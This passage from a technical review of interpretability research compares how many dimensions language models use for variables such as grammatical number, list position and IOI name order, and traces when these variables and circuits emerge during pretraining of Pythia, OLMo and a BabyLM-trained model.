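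Pîslar and colleagues defined these subspaces within the joined vectors of all six prompt tokens, not within the vector at one token. Each token's vector has 768 dimensions, so the joined vector has 4,608. The three subspace sizes, 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, are 1.4%, 2.8% and 5.6% of that. A single number has 10 possible values, a sum of two has 19 and the total has 28, so the average vectors for these values span at most 9, 18 and 27 dimensions. Even the smallest subspace, with 64 dimensions, was more than twice as large as the 27 needed to span the averages for the total. The results were stable across sizes, so 64 dimensions did about as well as 256, but it is unknown whether 27 would have been enough.

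Large subspaces also make it easier to find a variable in layers before the model has computed it. With 256 dimensions, the exchange for the total worked perfectly at every layer, including the first few, where the model still held the three numbers separately. The subspace probably had room for all three numbers, and replacing all of them also replaces the total. Pîslar and colleagues call this causal model trivial because it specifies no steps between the inputs and the answer.

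The problem is clearer in their second task, on logical expressions. The variables are two-valued, and the subspace again has 256 dimensions, out of 11,520 for fifteen tokens. But there are only 64 possible inputs, and the differences between 64 vectors span at most 63 dimensions. The subspace is only 2.2% of the space, yet it could contain everything that distinguishes one input from another, so a small percentage doesn't guarantee that the rank restricts the search at all.

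Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, obtained the rank differently. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with twelve examples of a relation, such as countries paired with their capitals, followed by a new case to complete. The variable is which of 34 relations the examples share. At layer 30 of 32, they found the directions in which the activations vary together with the target outputs, and kept enough of them to account for 98% of this shared variation. That took 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions.

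The number of dimensions depends on the threshold. A cut-off of 90% would have given a smaller subspace, and one of 99.9% a larger one. The relation alone can't account for all the dimensions, because the averages for 34 relations span at most 33. The rest of the subspace must hold something else, perhaps information about the particular answers.

Tang and colleagues did run a test that rank sweeps usually lack. They shuffled the answers in the examples, which reduced accuracy from 66.0% to 40.0%, and then restored parts of the vector from the intact prompt. Restoring the whole vector brought accuracy back to 65.5%. Restoring only the 73-dimensional subspace brought it to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the loss, and restoring only the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%.

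Restoring those 4,023 dimensions alone didn't help, so they probably don't hold a second usable copy of the relation. They still matter, since restoring the whole vector worked better than restoring the subspace alone, but they seem to contribute only when the subspace is restored too. In a related test, the researchers replaced the contents of the subspace with those from a different relation, and the model switched to that relation in 58.8% of cases. Doing the same with random subspaces and subspaces from unrelated tasks, all of the same size, caused a switch in 2.3% and 3.3% of cases, respectively.

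### How Boundless DAS learns the boundary

Trying every rank for a vector with 4,096 dimensions would take 4,096 searches at every site. In 2023, Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the rank together with the subspace. It rotates the whole vector, learns a boundary b, and assigns only the rotated coordinates below b to the variable.

A sharp boundary would give gradient descent nothing to work with, because moving it from 3.2 to 3.3 wouldn't change which coordinates the exchange includes. Boundless DAS therefore begins with a blurred one. Each rotated coordinate of the new vector is a mixture of the source's value and the base's. For a variable that starts at the first coordinate, the source's share of coordinate k is roughly

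1 / (1 + e^((k − b)/β))

where β sets the amount of blur. With b = 3 and β = 1, the source contributes 0.88 of the first coordinate, 0.73 of the second, 0.50 of the third, 0.27 of the fourth and 0.12 of the fifth. A small change in b now changes every share, so the loss responds to it. During training β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the source's share is above 0.999 for the second coordinate and below 0.001 for the fourth. Before the final test, the method rounds every share to 0 or 1.

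Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the task of determining whether a price lies between two bounds. Their main causal model has two variables: whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one. The best IIA for this causal model was 0.86, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. In a sample of 100 training runs, the successful ones converged to 5% to 10% of the vector for each variable, or about 205 to 410 dimensions.

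That is a lot of dimensions for a variable with two values. Wu and colleagues trained a subspace for the lower-bound variable on prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, and its IIA was 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a test range of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. This result counts against the explanation that Alpaca needs so many dimensions because it uses different directions for different price ranges.

The boundary probably stopped well above the smallest rank that would work. IIA stayed steady as the boundary shrank, so the dimensions removed were unnecessary, and nothing indicates that the search had removed all the unnecessary ones by the end. The 5% to 10% figure is therefore best read as an upper limit. An ordinary sweep from rank 1 upwards, at the layer and token where Boundless DAS succeeded, would show how far below that limit the true number is.

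With so many dimensions, the search could also have been fitting noise. Wu and colleagues ran it on the first layer of a network with the same architecture and random weights, where it reached an IIA of up to 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always choosing the most frequent answer. When they changed the prompts, IIA fell to 0 in the random network but barely changed in Alpaca.

### When extra dimensions do harm

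An ordinary interchange test doesn't penalise a subspace for being too large. If exchanging the whole vector gives the right answer, any subspace that contains the variable can pass. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on facts about cities, people, objects, verbs and occupations, adds a penalty by checking whether the exchange also changes other facts. For Paris, a model can give the country (France), the continent (Europe) and the language (French). Replacing Paris's values in the continent subspace with Tokyo's should change "Europe" to "Asia" and leave the language unchanged.

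The benchmark's score is therefore the average of how often the exchange changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others unchanged. Huang and colleagues tested subspaces with about 1% to 50% of the vector's dimensions in Llama2-7B. Larger subspaces generally changed the intended attribute more often, but they also disturbed the others more. Because of this tradeoff, the rank has a best value rather than just a lower limit.

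Ordinary DAS trains the subspace only to produce the intended change. Huang and colleagues added a second loss term to keep other attributes unchanged. This version scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompts, compared with 56.5% and 57.3% for ordinary DAS and about 40% for exchanging the whole vector. It did well with subspaces of about 164 dimensions, or 4% of the vector.

No method came near 100%. All five methods that used labelled data had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. A rank sweep wouldn't reveal this problem for the low-rank hypothesis. Each attribute may need few dimensions, but if changing the country always also changes the language, those dimensions don't belong to one variable alone. The failure might still come from the methods, or from the restriction to the last token of the entity's name.

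The original benchmark covers one model. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark of interpretability methods, includes a version that tests a Llama model and a Gemma model on the continents, countries and languages of cities. Exchanging the whole vector fails to separate these attributes, while DAS begins to separate them in the middle layers, at the last token of the city's name. This is evidence that the attributes have a similar location in both families, but it doesn't show whether the two models need similar numbers of dimensions.

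### Variable, model or method

The table compares these results and includes the rank-1 results for grammatical number in Pythia for reference. "Values" is the number of values the variable can take.

| Variable | Values | Model | Rank | Width | Share of width | Origin of the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number | 2 | Pythia 70M to 6.9B | 1 | 512 to 4,096 | 0.02% to 0.2% | Fixed beforehand |
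| Situation that supplies the colour | 2 | Qwen2.5-3B | 1 to 4 | 2,048 | 0.05% to 0.2% | Sweep from 1 |
| Situation that supplies the colour | 2 | Pythia-2.8B | 1 | 2,560 | 0.04% | Sweep from 1 |
| Place in a list | 7 | Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 4,096 | 0.02% | Direction of greatest variance |
| Relation in the examples | 34 | Llama-3-8B | 68 to 73 | 4,096 | 1.7% to 1.8% | 98% threshold |
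| Numbers and their sums | 10 to 28 | GPT-2 small, fine-tuned | 64 to 256 | 4,608 (six tokens) | 1.4% to 5.6% | Three sizes tested |
| Parts of a logical expression | 2 | GPT-2 small, fine-tuned | 256 | 11,520 (fifteen tokens) | 2.2% | Fixed beforehand |
| Attribute of an entity | Varies | Llama2-7B | About 164 | 4,096 | 4% | Several sizes compared |
| Price above or below a bound | 2 | Alpaca 7B | 205 to 410 | 4,096 | 5% to 10% | Learned boundary |

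Every variable fits into a subspace with at most a tenth of the layer's dimensions, as the low-rank hypothesis predicts. But the researchers chose several of these ranks themselves, and they mostly report variables for which the search succeeded. If a variable needed half the layer's dimensions, they would probably have searched for it at a smaller rank and failed to find it.

The reported ranks vary with the method used to find them. Researchers who started from one dimension found that one or a few were enough, while those who started from 64, or from a large subspace that they allowed to shrink, reported dozens or hundreds. The number of values a variable can take doesn't explain the differences, since place in a list has seven values and the lowest rank, while the price variables have two values and the highest. The tasks also differ, so the method may not fully explain the ranks, but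 none of the studies that reported larger ranks ruled out a much smaller subspace.

Only the studies of situations and list order determined a rank in several model families, and both found similar ranks across them. Within Pythia, one direction was enough for grammatical number at every width from 512 to 4,096. The number of dimensions needed therefore seems to stay constant as models grow wider, while their share of the width falls by a factor of eight over this range.

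## When the subspaces appear during pretraining

The comparisons so far all use fully trained models. Researchers can also rerun the subspace search on saved checkpoints to see when a model acquires a variable.

The studies count training in steps, tokens or words. In Pythia, step 1,000 comes after 2.1 billion tokens, step 3,000 after 6.3 billion and step 10,000 after 21 billion.

### Two grammatical variables in Pythia 1B

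Arora and colleagues reran their rank-1 search on checkpoints of Pythia 1B for two tasks. In the first, the variable is whether the subject is negated. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence with "The" in place of "No" needs "some". In the finished model, this information moves from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to the last token, "landed", in the later layers.

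After 2.1 billion tokens, the exchange works mainly at the two ends of this path, the first word (in every layer except the last) and "landed". By 4.2 billion tokens, it also works at "has" in the middle layers, while at the first word it now works only in the early layers. By 6.3 billion, it also works at "that", so all the positions on the path are in use after about 2% of training.

The second task is a filler-gap dependency. "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" is complete, but with "that" instead of "who" it needs an object such as "him". This variable takes longer to learn. At 4.2 billion tokens, the exchange works at "who" or "that", at the following "the" and at the last token. It works at the verb "forged" only after 21 billion tokens.

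### A direct route first, relay positions later

In both tasks, the model first learns to move the information straight from the word that differs to the last token, and only later in training uses most of the positions in between. This is probably because the direct route is easier to learn. The last token can attend to "No", so one attention head could be enough. A route through "that" and "has" needs several heads in successive layers, and a head that reads from "has" is useless until another head has written the negation there.

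It is less clear why the model adds relay positions. Perhaps the direct route is too crude. In "The athlete that no minister loved has landed", the "no" belongs to the relative clause, so it doesn't allow "any" after the main verb. If the last token attended to every earlier "no", the model would get this sentence wrong, whereas a route through "has" could carry only the negation of the main subject. The sentence pairs in CausalGym can't test this explanation, because their negation always belongs to the main subject.

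The direct route also affects comparisons of depth. At 2.1 billion tokens, the exchange at the first word, "No", works after every layer except the last, when the vector there can no longer influence the answer. The model can therefore still be using the negation from "No" in its sixteenth and final layer. By 4.2 billion tokens, the exchange at "No" works only in the early layers. The relative depth at which a variable leaves its first position can thus change a great deal as one model trains, and two models might differ only because they are at different stages of training.

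The search might favour the first and last tokens. "No" and "The" produce very different vectors at the first position even in a network that has learned little, and the answer depends most directly on the vector at the last token. A spurious effect like the one DAS found in this model before training could therefore easily arise at either position.

The probe results make this explanation less likely. A probe doesn't use the model's answers, yet its results largely match those of DAS on which positions matter most at each layer. The probe's effect sizes are also more believable. In the finished model, swapping the probe's direction has an effect of 4.33 on the "any" task and 6.23 on the filler-gap task, almost exactly the same as swapping the whole vector (4.41 and 6.22). The DAS effects are 10.51 and 11.82. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the larger DAS effects on CausalGym to an excess effect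 rather than a better choice of position. The evidence therefore supports the order in which positions join more strongly than any date based on the size of the DAS effect.

### How sudden the stages are

Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns both mechanisms in discrete stages rather than gradually. The checkpoints support one part of this conclusion, that different positions join the mechanisms at different times, much better than the other part, that each position joins suddenly.

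Pythia has no saved checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so a gradual rise within either interval looks the same as a sudden jump. Suppose the effect at "has" rises evenly from 0 at step 1,000 to 6 at step 2,000 in one model, but stays at 0 until step 1,500 and then jumps to 6 in another. Both models would show an effect of 0 at the first checkpoint and 6 at the second. The interval from step 1,000 to step 2,000 is only 0.7% of the full run, but the amount of text the model has read doubles during it.

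The order of the stages is clearer, at least in this one training run. The word "has" joined between 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, and "that" joined between 4.2 and 6.3 billion. "forged" is dated only to "after step 10,000", with no upper limit.

Using another public model wouldn't necessarily show the timing in more detail. The probing study *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) covers 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, up to about 76 billion tokens, but these are also 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart. To find out how sudden the stages are, researchers would probably have to retrain a model and save checkpoints more often during the first few thousand steps.

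### One variable with several dates

Sutter and colleagues tracked the variable for name order in the IOI task through the training of Pythia 410M. They used linear maps and reversible networks with one, two, four or eight layers. The model begins to do the task at around step 3,000, or 6.3 billion tokens.

With the eight-layer network as the map, IIA is nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one before training. With the one-layer and two-layer networks, it reaches a perfect score only as training advances. With a linear map, it follows the model's accuracy and comes close to perfect only at the end. Depending on the map, the same variable in the same model could therefore seem to be present before the first training step or to appear only some time after 6.3 billion tokens.

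The earliest of these dates is not evidence of learning, since an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to any network. The linear date is more credible, but it adds little to what the model's accuracy already shows, because accuracy sets a rough ceiling on linear IIA. The linear curve shows when the model first uses the variable for IOI. The model might track the order of the names earlier for some other purpose, but this search would miss that because it scores only one kind of answer.

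The four-layer network's IIA is nearly perfect before training but drops noticeably at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to word frequency by then, so that its predictions depend little on context. An exchange in the middle layer has little effect if the output hardly depends on that layer.

This complicates the use of the untrained model as a baseline. If the untrained model scores 0.99 and the checkpoint at step 1,000 scores 0.80, the margin is −0.19. The untrained model never had the variable, so the drop can't mean that training removed it. The score fell because the power of the search changed with the model. A control task at every checkpoint would track such changes, though it is a strict standard.

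The date assigned to a variable also depends on the threshold and on whether the untrained score is subtracted. Suppose a search finds effects of 3, 4, 7 and 10 at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. If the variable counts as present once the effect passes 5, it appears at step 2,000. Subtracting the untrained score of 3 leaves 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the same threshold then gives step 3,000. A threshold of 3.5 on the raw scores gives step 1,000. These dates span 4.2 billion tokens without any error in the search.

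Log odds-ratios grow with a model's confidence, so an effect may also cross the threshold long after the subspace starts to fully determine the answer.

A variable may also disappear later in training. In their small equality network, Sutter and colleagues found some alignment with an algorithm that copies the first input, especially at the third layer, during the first half of training, but it weakened in the second half. In the network for the logical task, linear IIA for the variables of "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" rose in the last two layers and then fell, while IIA measured with reversible networks stayed close to perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that this network may have encoded the variables linearly at first and non-linearly later. If so, someone using a linear search would wrongly conclude that the network had lost them. A study that compares only untrained and finished models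 would miss both the rise and the fall.

### Questions and topicalised sentences in a small model

Pythia has been trained on more than two billion tokens by the first checkpoint at which Arora and colleagues describe a grammatical effect. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) studies a model with a training corpus about a twentieth of that size. The model has the 12-layer architecture of GPT-2 small and was trained on the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words chosen to resemble the language an English-speaking child encounters by about age 12. The corpus includes conversations, subtitles from children's television and simplified Wikipedia articles.

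The variable is again whether a sentence contains a filler. Desai and Nair compared questions, such as "What did the student read", with topicalised sentences, which move the object to the front, as in "The student, the teacher liked". Speech to children contains many questions but almost no topicalised sentences. In both constructions, a punctuation mark should follow the verb if there is a filler, and a word such as "him" if there isn't.

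The study ran rank-1 DAS at every layer and at six positions, with at least six random seeds. It used ten checkpoints from 1 to 10 million words of training and nine more up to 100 million. The score is the log odds-ratio at the best layer. For directions trained and tested on questions, it rises from about 0.8 at 1 million words to 10.56 at 100 million. Effects are generally around 3 at 10 million words and pass 8 after about 50 million.

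The effects continue to rise over nine further checkpoints, up to 1,000 million words, and begin to level off at around 500 to 700 million. This later growth comes from repeated text, since the model read the same corpus nine more times during this period.

Desai and Nair treat effects of 3 to 6 as emerging or moderate structure and effects above 8 as strong. By these thresholds, the variable begins to emerge at about 10 million words and is well established by about 50 million. They consider this late compared with children, who show sensitivity to such dependencies at about 18 months but have heard 10 million words only by some point between ages 2 and 5.

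The thresholds come from the CausalGym results for the smallest and largest Pythia models. Those results are averages over layers, but Desai and Nair use the result from the best layer. If the effects at four layers are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average is 4 and the best is 10, so the same model would count as moderate on one measure and strong on the other.

An effect of 3 is also weak evidence of a variable, since DAS reaches 3.23 in Pythia 14M on a filler-gap task that the model can't do. Desai and Nair report no control task and no search on an untrained copy of the model. The low score at 1 million words can't fully replace these baselines, because a model at that stage may hardly use context, and the search would then fail for the same reason as at step 1,000 in Pythia 410M. The date of 10 million words is therefore doubtful, while 50 million is better supported but still lacks a proper baseline.

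Desai and Nair raised the number of training steps for the search from 16 to 80 because the directions were undertrained at 16, the setting used in the earlier Pythia study. They chose 80 using the checkpoint at 100 million words. If earlier checkpoints need a longer search, their scores are too low and the variable seems to appear later than it does.

With these more closely spaced checkpoints, the effect grows steadily. This is consistent with the stages in Pythia 1B, because the score from the best layer can rise smoothly even as new positions start to show an effect one at a time. Some of the growth may also come from the model becoming more confident. A complete reversal produces an effect of 3 when the model starts at odds of about 4.5 to 1, and an effect of 10.56 when it starts at roughly 200 to 1.

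### Transfer between the two constructions

Desai and Nair also tested each direction on the construction it wasn't trained on. At 100 million words, the average effects were:

| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalised sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalised sentences | 7.82 | 9.79 |

A direction trained on topicalised sentences has 74% as much effect on questions as one trained on questions. Transfer from questions to topicalised sentences reaches 63%. The model therefore seems to share part of the variable between the two constructions. Transfer is stronger when the training and test fillers are both animate or both inanimate, as Boguraev and colleagues found in the larger Pythia models.

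Punctuation could be a simpler explanation for some of this transfer. Both constructions call for punctuation after the verb, so a direction that only makes punctuation more likely would work on both. Desai and Nair mention this possible confound. Boguraev and colleagues had a control task for it, and the small model should be tested with one too.

Over the checkpoints up to 100 million words, transfer from topicalised sentences to questions was stronger than transfer in the other direction, by 0.57 on average. Desai and Nair had expected directions to transfer better from questions, the more common construction. They suggest that the model may develop a representation of questions that is too specific to transfer well, while what it learns about topicalised sentences reflects a more general mechanism.

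In the Pythia study, Boguraev and colleagues found the pattern that Desai and Nair had expected, with frequent constructions mostly acting as sources of transfer and topicalisation mostly receiving it. Both studies examined the same variable at the same rank, so their different results are some evidence against universality. But the models differ in size and in the kind and amount of training text, and the difference in results may be temporary. Desai and Nair's paper is inconsistent on this last point. According to the text, the two directions of transfer become similar after 100 million words, but according to a figure caption, the asymmetry persists and increases slightly.

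### Which dates can be compared

| Study | Model | Variable | Map and rank | Reported date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Pythia 1B | Negated subject | Linear, 1 | Ends of the path by 2.1 billion tokens, "has" by 4.2 billion, "that" by 6.3 billion |
| Arora and colleagues | Pythia 1B | Filler | Linear, 1 | First positions by 4.2 billion tokens, "forged" after 21 billion |
| Sutter and colleagues | Pythia 410M | Order of names | Linear, 512 | Rises with accuracy, from about 6.3 billion tokens |
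| Sutter and colleagues | Pythia 410M | Order of names | Eight-layer network, 512 | Before training |
| Desai and Nair | GPT-2 small architecture | Filler | Linear, 1 | Effect of about 3 at 10 million words, above 8 after about 50 million |

The first two rows have the same model, map and rank, so they support the claim that Pythia 1B learns to use negation before it learns this filler-gap dependency. The table gives almost no evidence on whether separately trained models acquire a variable at the same time, because no two rows give the timing of the same variable in different models with the same sentences, map and baseline.

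The most comparable results are those for the filler in Pythia 1B and in the small model. Taken literally, they place its appearance at 4.2 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and about 50 million words in the small model, a factor of roughly 80. But the sentences in CausalGym are much harder, with the gap inside a prepositional phrase within an embedded clause. Arora and colleagues also judged when the filler appeared by which positions matter, while Desai and Nair used the size of the best effect.

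Even the number of tokens isn't an entirely fair measure for comparing training progress across models. Pythia updates its weights once per 2.1 million tokens, so it makes only about 24 updates in its first 50 million tokens. It could hardly have learned much grammar by then, whatever the text. A model with smaller batches makes more updates on the same amount of text and may reach the same stage after fewer tokens. Studies that compare families should therefore report both tokens and updates.

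Comparing Pythia runs with different random seeds would avoid most of these problems, since model size, batch size and number of tokens stay the same. Sutter and colleagues used five such runs of the 410M model but tested each only before training and at the end, so their results can't show whether the variable appears at the same point in every run.

### Nearby evidence from OLMo

Two studies of OLMo models intervene on checkpoints without searching for a subspace. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares OLMo-1B after about 4 billion tokens with the finished model, on a task where the model must choose between a repeated name and another. The researchers replaced the vectors at the second mention of the repeated name, in layers 4 to 7, with vectors from a similar sentence without the repetition, and measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

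At the early checkpoint, where accuracy was 44%, the replacement raised this difference by 0.04. In the finished model, where accuracy was 100%, it lowered it by 5.14. The vectors at the second mention went from slightly harming the right answer to strongly supporting it. A probe might find the repetition at both checkpoints, even though its effect on the answer reversed. Finding when a causal variable appears therefore requires checking the direction of its effect as well as whether the information is present.

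*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) runs the same tests on OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, so it allows a better comparison of timing during pretraining than any pair in the table, though its interventions switch off attention heads. The prompts contain labeled examples, and both models copy a repeated label by the first checkpoint tested, which is after 21 billion tokens for the 1B model and 42 billion for the 7B.

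When every label has occurred only once, the 7B model learns to withhold a label after far less text than the 1B model. The 1B model still gives a label on 60% of such prompts at 315 billion tokens and on 13% at 839 billion, while the 7B model is down to 17% at 42 billion. The last ability to appear is choosing the label that fits the class of the new item. The 7B model can do this with 67% accuracy by 630 billion tokens, but the 1B model never learns it. The abilities appear in a compatible order in both models.

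## What circuits and behaviour show about the same training runs

How early in training a subspace search finds a variable depends on the map, the threshold and how well the search works at each checkpoint. Researchers can check this timing against circuits and behaviour, because they can measure both without learning a subspace.

A circuit is the set of attention heads and MLPs that carry out a task, and the connections between them. For grammatical number in "The author near the senators", the subspace is the direction that holds "singular" in the vector at "senators". The circuit includes the heads that move this information there and the components that use it to choose the verb.

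To test a circuit, researchers run the model on an ordinary prompt but replace the values on all connections outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt. In the IOI task, the ordinary prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted one has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is faithful, meaning it is enough to produce the behaviour.

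Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in this way at every checkpoint of the Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B. For the 6.9B and 12B models, they measured only behaviour because tracing would have taken too much compute. Their method uses gradients to estimate how much worse the model would do if a given connection carried the corrupted value. It then keeps the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance, up to a limit of 5% of all connections.

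Circuit discovery is still a search, but it can only keep or drop connections that the model already has. Unlike DAS, it can't combine two unrelated directions into a new one. It needs a model that can do the task, so circuits from the earliest checkpoints mean little.

### Abilities and heads at similar token counts

The study covers four tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer numbers above 32. All the models except the 70M reach about the same performance on each task, mostly after similar amounts of text. On IOI, though, the models from 410M to 2.8B learn fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learn at about the same pace as the 160M.

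The heads behind these abilities also appear at similar times. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, emerge in most models soon after 2 billion training tokens. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"), emerge at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name in IOI, emerge between 2 and 8 billion tokens. These timings fit the results of the subspace searches, which showed the negation path in Pythia 1B filling in between 2.1 and 6.3 billion tokens.

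The agreement is fairly coarse. There are only about four saved checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while the amount of training text quadruples. Tigges and colleagues also rescaled each model's curve before comparing the models, so the curves show when a function grows but not whether it becomes equally strong in every model.

### Heads change while the steps stay the same

Individual heads are less stable than the abilities they support. In Pythia 160M, one head in the fifth layer became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, in the sixth of the model's 12 layers, lost that function towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer gained it. The relative depth of the function shifted from 0.5 to 1 within a single run, with no matching drop in performance. Two finished models could therefore differ this much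 in the depth of a function and still use the same method.

To find out whether the method itself had changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps of the IOI circuit:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads register that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt, and copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

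They then measured each step's importance by switching off the heads responsible for it and dividing the effect by that of switching off everything that could feed the same later step. For example, if switching off all the heads that feed the name movers lowers the preference for "Mary" by 4, and switching off only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 3, the S-inhibition heads account for 75% of the drop.

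These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable after the circuit had formed, in models from 160M to 2.8B. The researchers identified the heads for each role again at every checkpoint, which makes stability easier to find, but the shares would still have fallen if other parts of the model had taken over the computation. The one difference between sizes was that the 160M model's circuit, unlike those of the larger models, has no duplicate-token heads.

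Tigges and colleagues measured turnover with Jaccard similarity, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two four-component circuits that share two components have a similarity of 2/6, or 0.33. Circuits changed less in larger models, though the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training.

Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and number of circuit components was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. For subject-verb agreement it was 0.72, although one direction was enough to control grammatical number at every size tested. Larger models therefore seem to use more components for this task without needing more dimensions to represent grammatical number.

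### A fall below chance

*Copying Before Suppression* examines the start of IOI learning more closely and finds that accuracy falls before it rises. When the models choose between the two names, accuracy drops to 32% in Pythia 160M and 29% in Pythia 410M, both at step 2,000, and to 36% in Pythia 1B at step 1,000. Chance is 50%, so at this stage the models tend to choose the repeated name, "John".

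The preference for the repeated name is real but small in absolute terms. At its lowest point, the 160M model gives the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the right one 1.2%, and on nearly 99% of prompts its top prediction is neither. Its overall loss keeps falling meanwhile, so the loss curve doesn't reveal the problem.

The researchers also tested nine other training runs of the 160M model, which used different random seeds, orders of the training text or initial weights. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine, to between 15% and 36%, so the drop was not an accident of a single run. The subspace studies do not compare multiple runs over training in this way.

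This happens because the models learn to copy names before they learn to suppress the repeated one. The researchers selected heads that seemed to favour the repeated name, then replaced their output at the last token with their average output on prompts without a repetition. This increased all three models' preference for the right name. When the researchers changed only the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads favoured the new name instead, so they were copying whichever name they read.

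The suppressing head develops later. The researchers identified the most important suppressing head in each finished model and traced it back through training. In the 160M model, less than 1% of this head's attention from the last token goes to the second mention of the repeated name at step 2,000. That share is 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training.

The researchers then copied this head's final weights into the checkpoint where the model performed worst. This closed 35% of the gap to the finished model's preference in the 160M model, 68% in the 410M and 41% in the 1B. Copying eight other heads instead closed at most 11%. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 left accuracy below chance, so the immature head was not simply a weaker version of the final one.

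The suppressing heads in the three Pythia models are at relative depths of 0.75, 0.54 and 0.75. Two separately trained GPT-2 models both have the suppressing head in the eleventh of 12 layers, but it is a different head in each.

### The same place with the opposite effect

Across OLMo-1B's training checkpoints, the state at the second mention of the repeated name went from slightly harming the right answer to strongly supporting it. *Copying Before Suppression* finds the same reversal in Pythia, again by replacing the vectors at that token with vectors from a prompt without the repetition. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the repeated name's, averaged over prompts.

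In Pythia 160M at step 2,000, the score is −0.75, so the repeated name is about twice as likely as the right one. Replacing the vectors raises the score by 0.95. In the finished model, where the score is 3.79, the same replacement lowers it by 4.12. At the other positions tested, including the first mention of "John", the effect has the same sign at both checkpoints.

Related reversals appear in other models. The interventions in the table differ, so only the signs are comparable between rows.

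| Model | What the researchers replaced | Effect early in training | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | State at the second mention | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Pythia 2.8B | The second mention itself, in the prompt | +0.46 | −4.08 |
| Pythia 6.9B | State at the second mention | +0.84 | −4.12 |
| Pythia 12B | State at the second mention | +0.43 | −3.96 |
| GPT-2, first run | Output of the first MLP | +1.12 | −4.08 |
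| GPT-2, second run | Output of the first MLP | +1.47 | −4.61 |
| OLMo-1B | State at the second mention | +0.04 | −5.14 |

In both GPT-2 runs, replacing the head that later becomes the suppressing head had almost no effect at step 1,500, so the order of copying and suppression seems to hold there too. The early effect in OLMo-1B is tiny, perhaps because the only early checkpoint tested, at 4 billion tokens, missed the lowest point.

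Exchanging a single direction has an effect of (a·Δ)(a·w), so the effect could change sign during training while the variable stays in place. Suppose the difference between source and base, a·Δ, is 2 throughout training, while the later layers' response, a·w, changes from −0.5 to 2. The effect of the exchange then changes from −1 to 4, although the model stores the variable in the same way throughout.

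A DAS search at the early checkpoint would not select this direction, because exchanging values along it moves the output away from the answer the causal model predicts. The variable might therefore appear to be absent.

The IOI experiment replaced the whole vector, so it shows that the overall effect of everything stored at that place reversed, but it doesn't prove that a single variable did. Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effect as vectors from another prompt, which suggests that the effect came from disrupting the state rather than supplying a particular name. A direction at step 2,000 separated repeated names from new ones, but removing it made accuracy worse, so it can't be the source of the harm. The reversal is still a problem for comparisons between models, since two models can depend on the same token at the same depth for opposite reasons.

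Greater-Than shows a reversal, but subject-verb agreement does not. In Greater-Than, replacing the state at the last two digits of the starting year helps slightly at step 1,000 and does considerable harm at the end of training, in all three Pythia models. The 410M model is already above chance at step 1,000, so the state's role can reverse without the model falling below chance. In subject-verb agreement, replacing the state at the distracting noun ("senators") has a small positive effect throughout training. That fits the stable results for grammatical number, but it is a weak test because the verb agrees with the subject, not the distracting noun.

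### A mechanism that some models lack

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studies prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, for example "foo" after sentences about food and "bar" after film reviews. The model must then label a new sentence. In the fully trained models, heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the vector at its label. Reader heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with these stored classes and copy the matching label. With two classes, the stored class takes up one direction, as expected from the number of possible values.

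The researchers find this method in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They distinguish the parts that attention makes unavoidable from those that could have turned out differently in training. Only agreement on the second kind provides much evidence of universality, and the models partly differ on those parts. When no label in the prompt repeats, Llama still gives a label 67% of the time and Qwen only 10%. In Qwen and SmolLM3, nearly two thirds of the reader heads' effect on the answer passes through later layers, while in Llama the effect reaches the answer without them.

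Location is also a poor guide here because matching locations might reflect a shared starting point rather than a general tendency. The five strongest reader heads in Qwen3 4B and 8B have the same layer and head numbers, even though head numbers have no fixed meaning in models with independent initial weights. The researchers couldn't tell whether initialisation, data order or the task was responsible.

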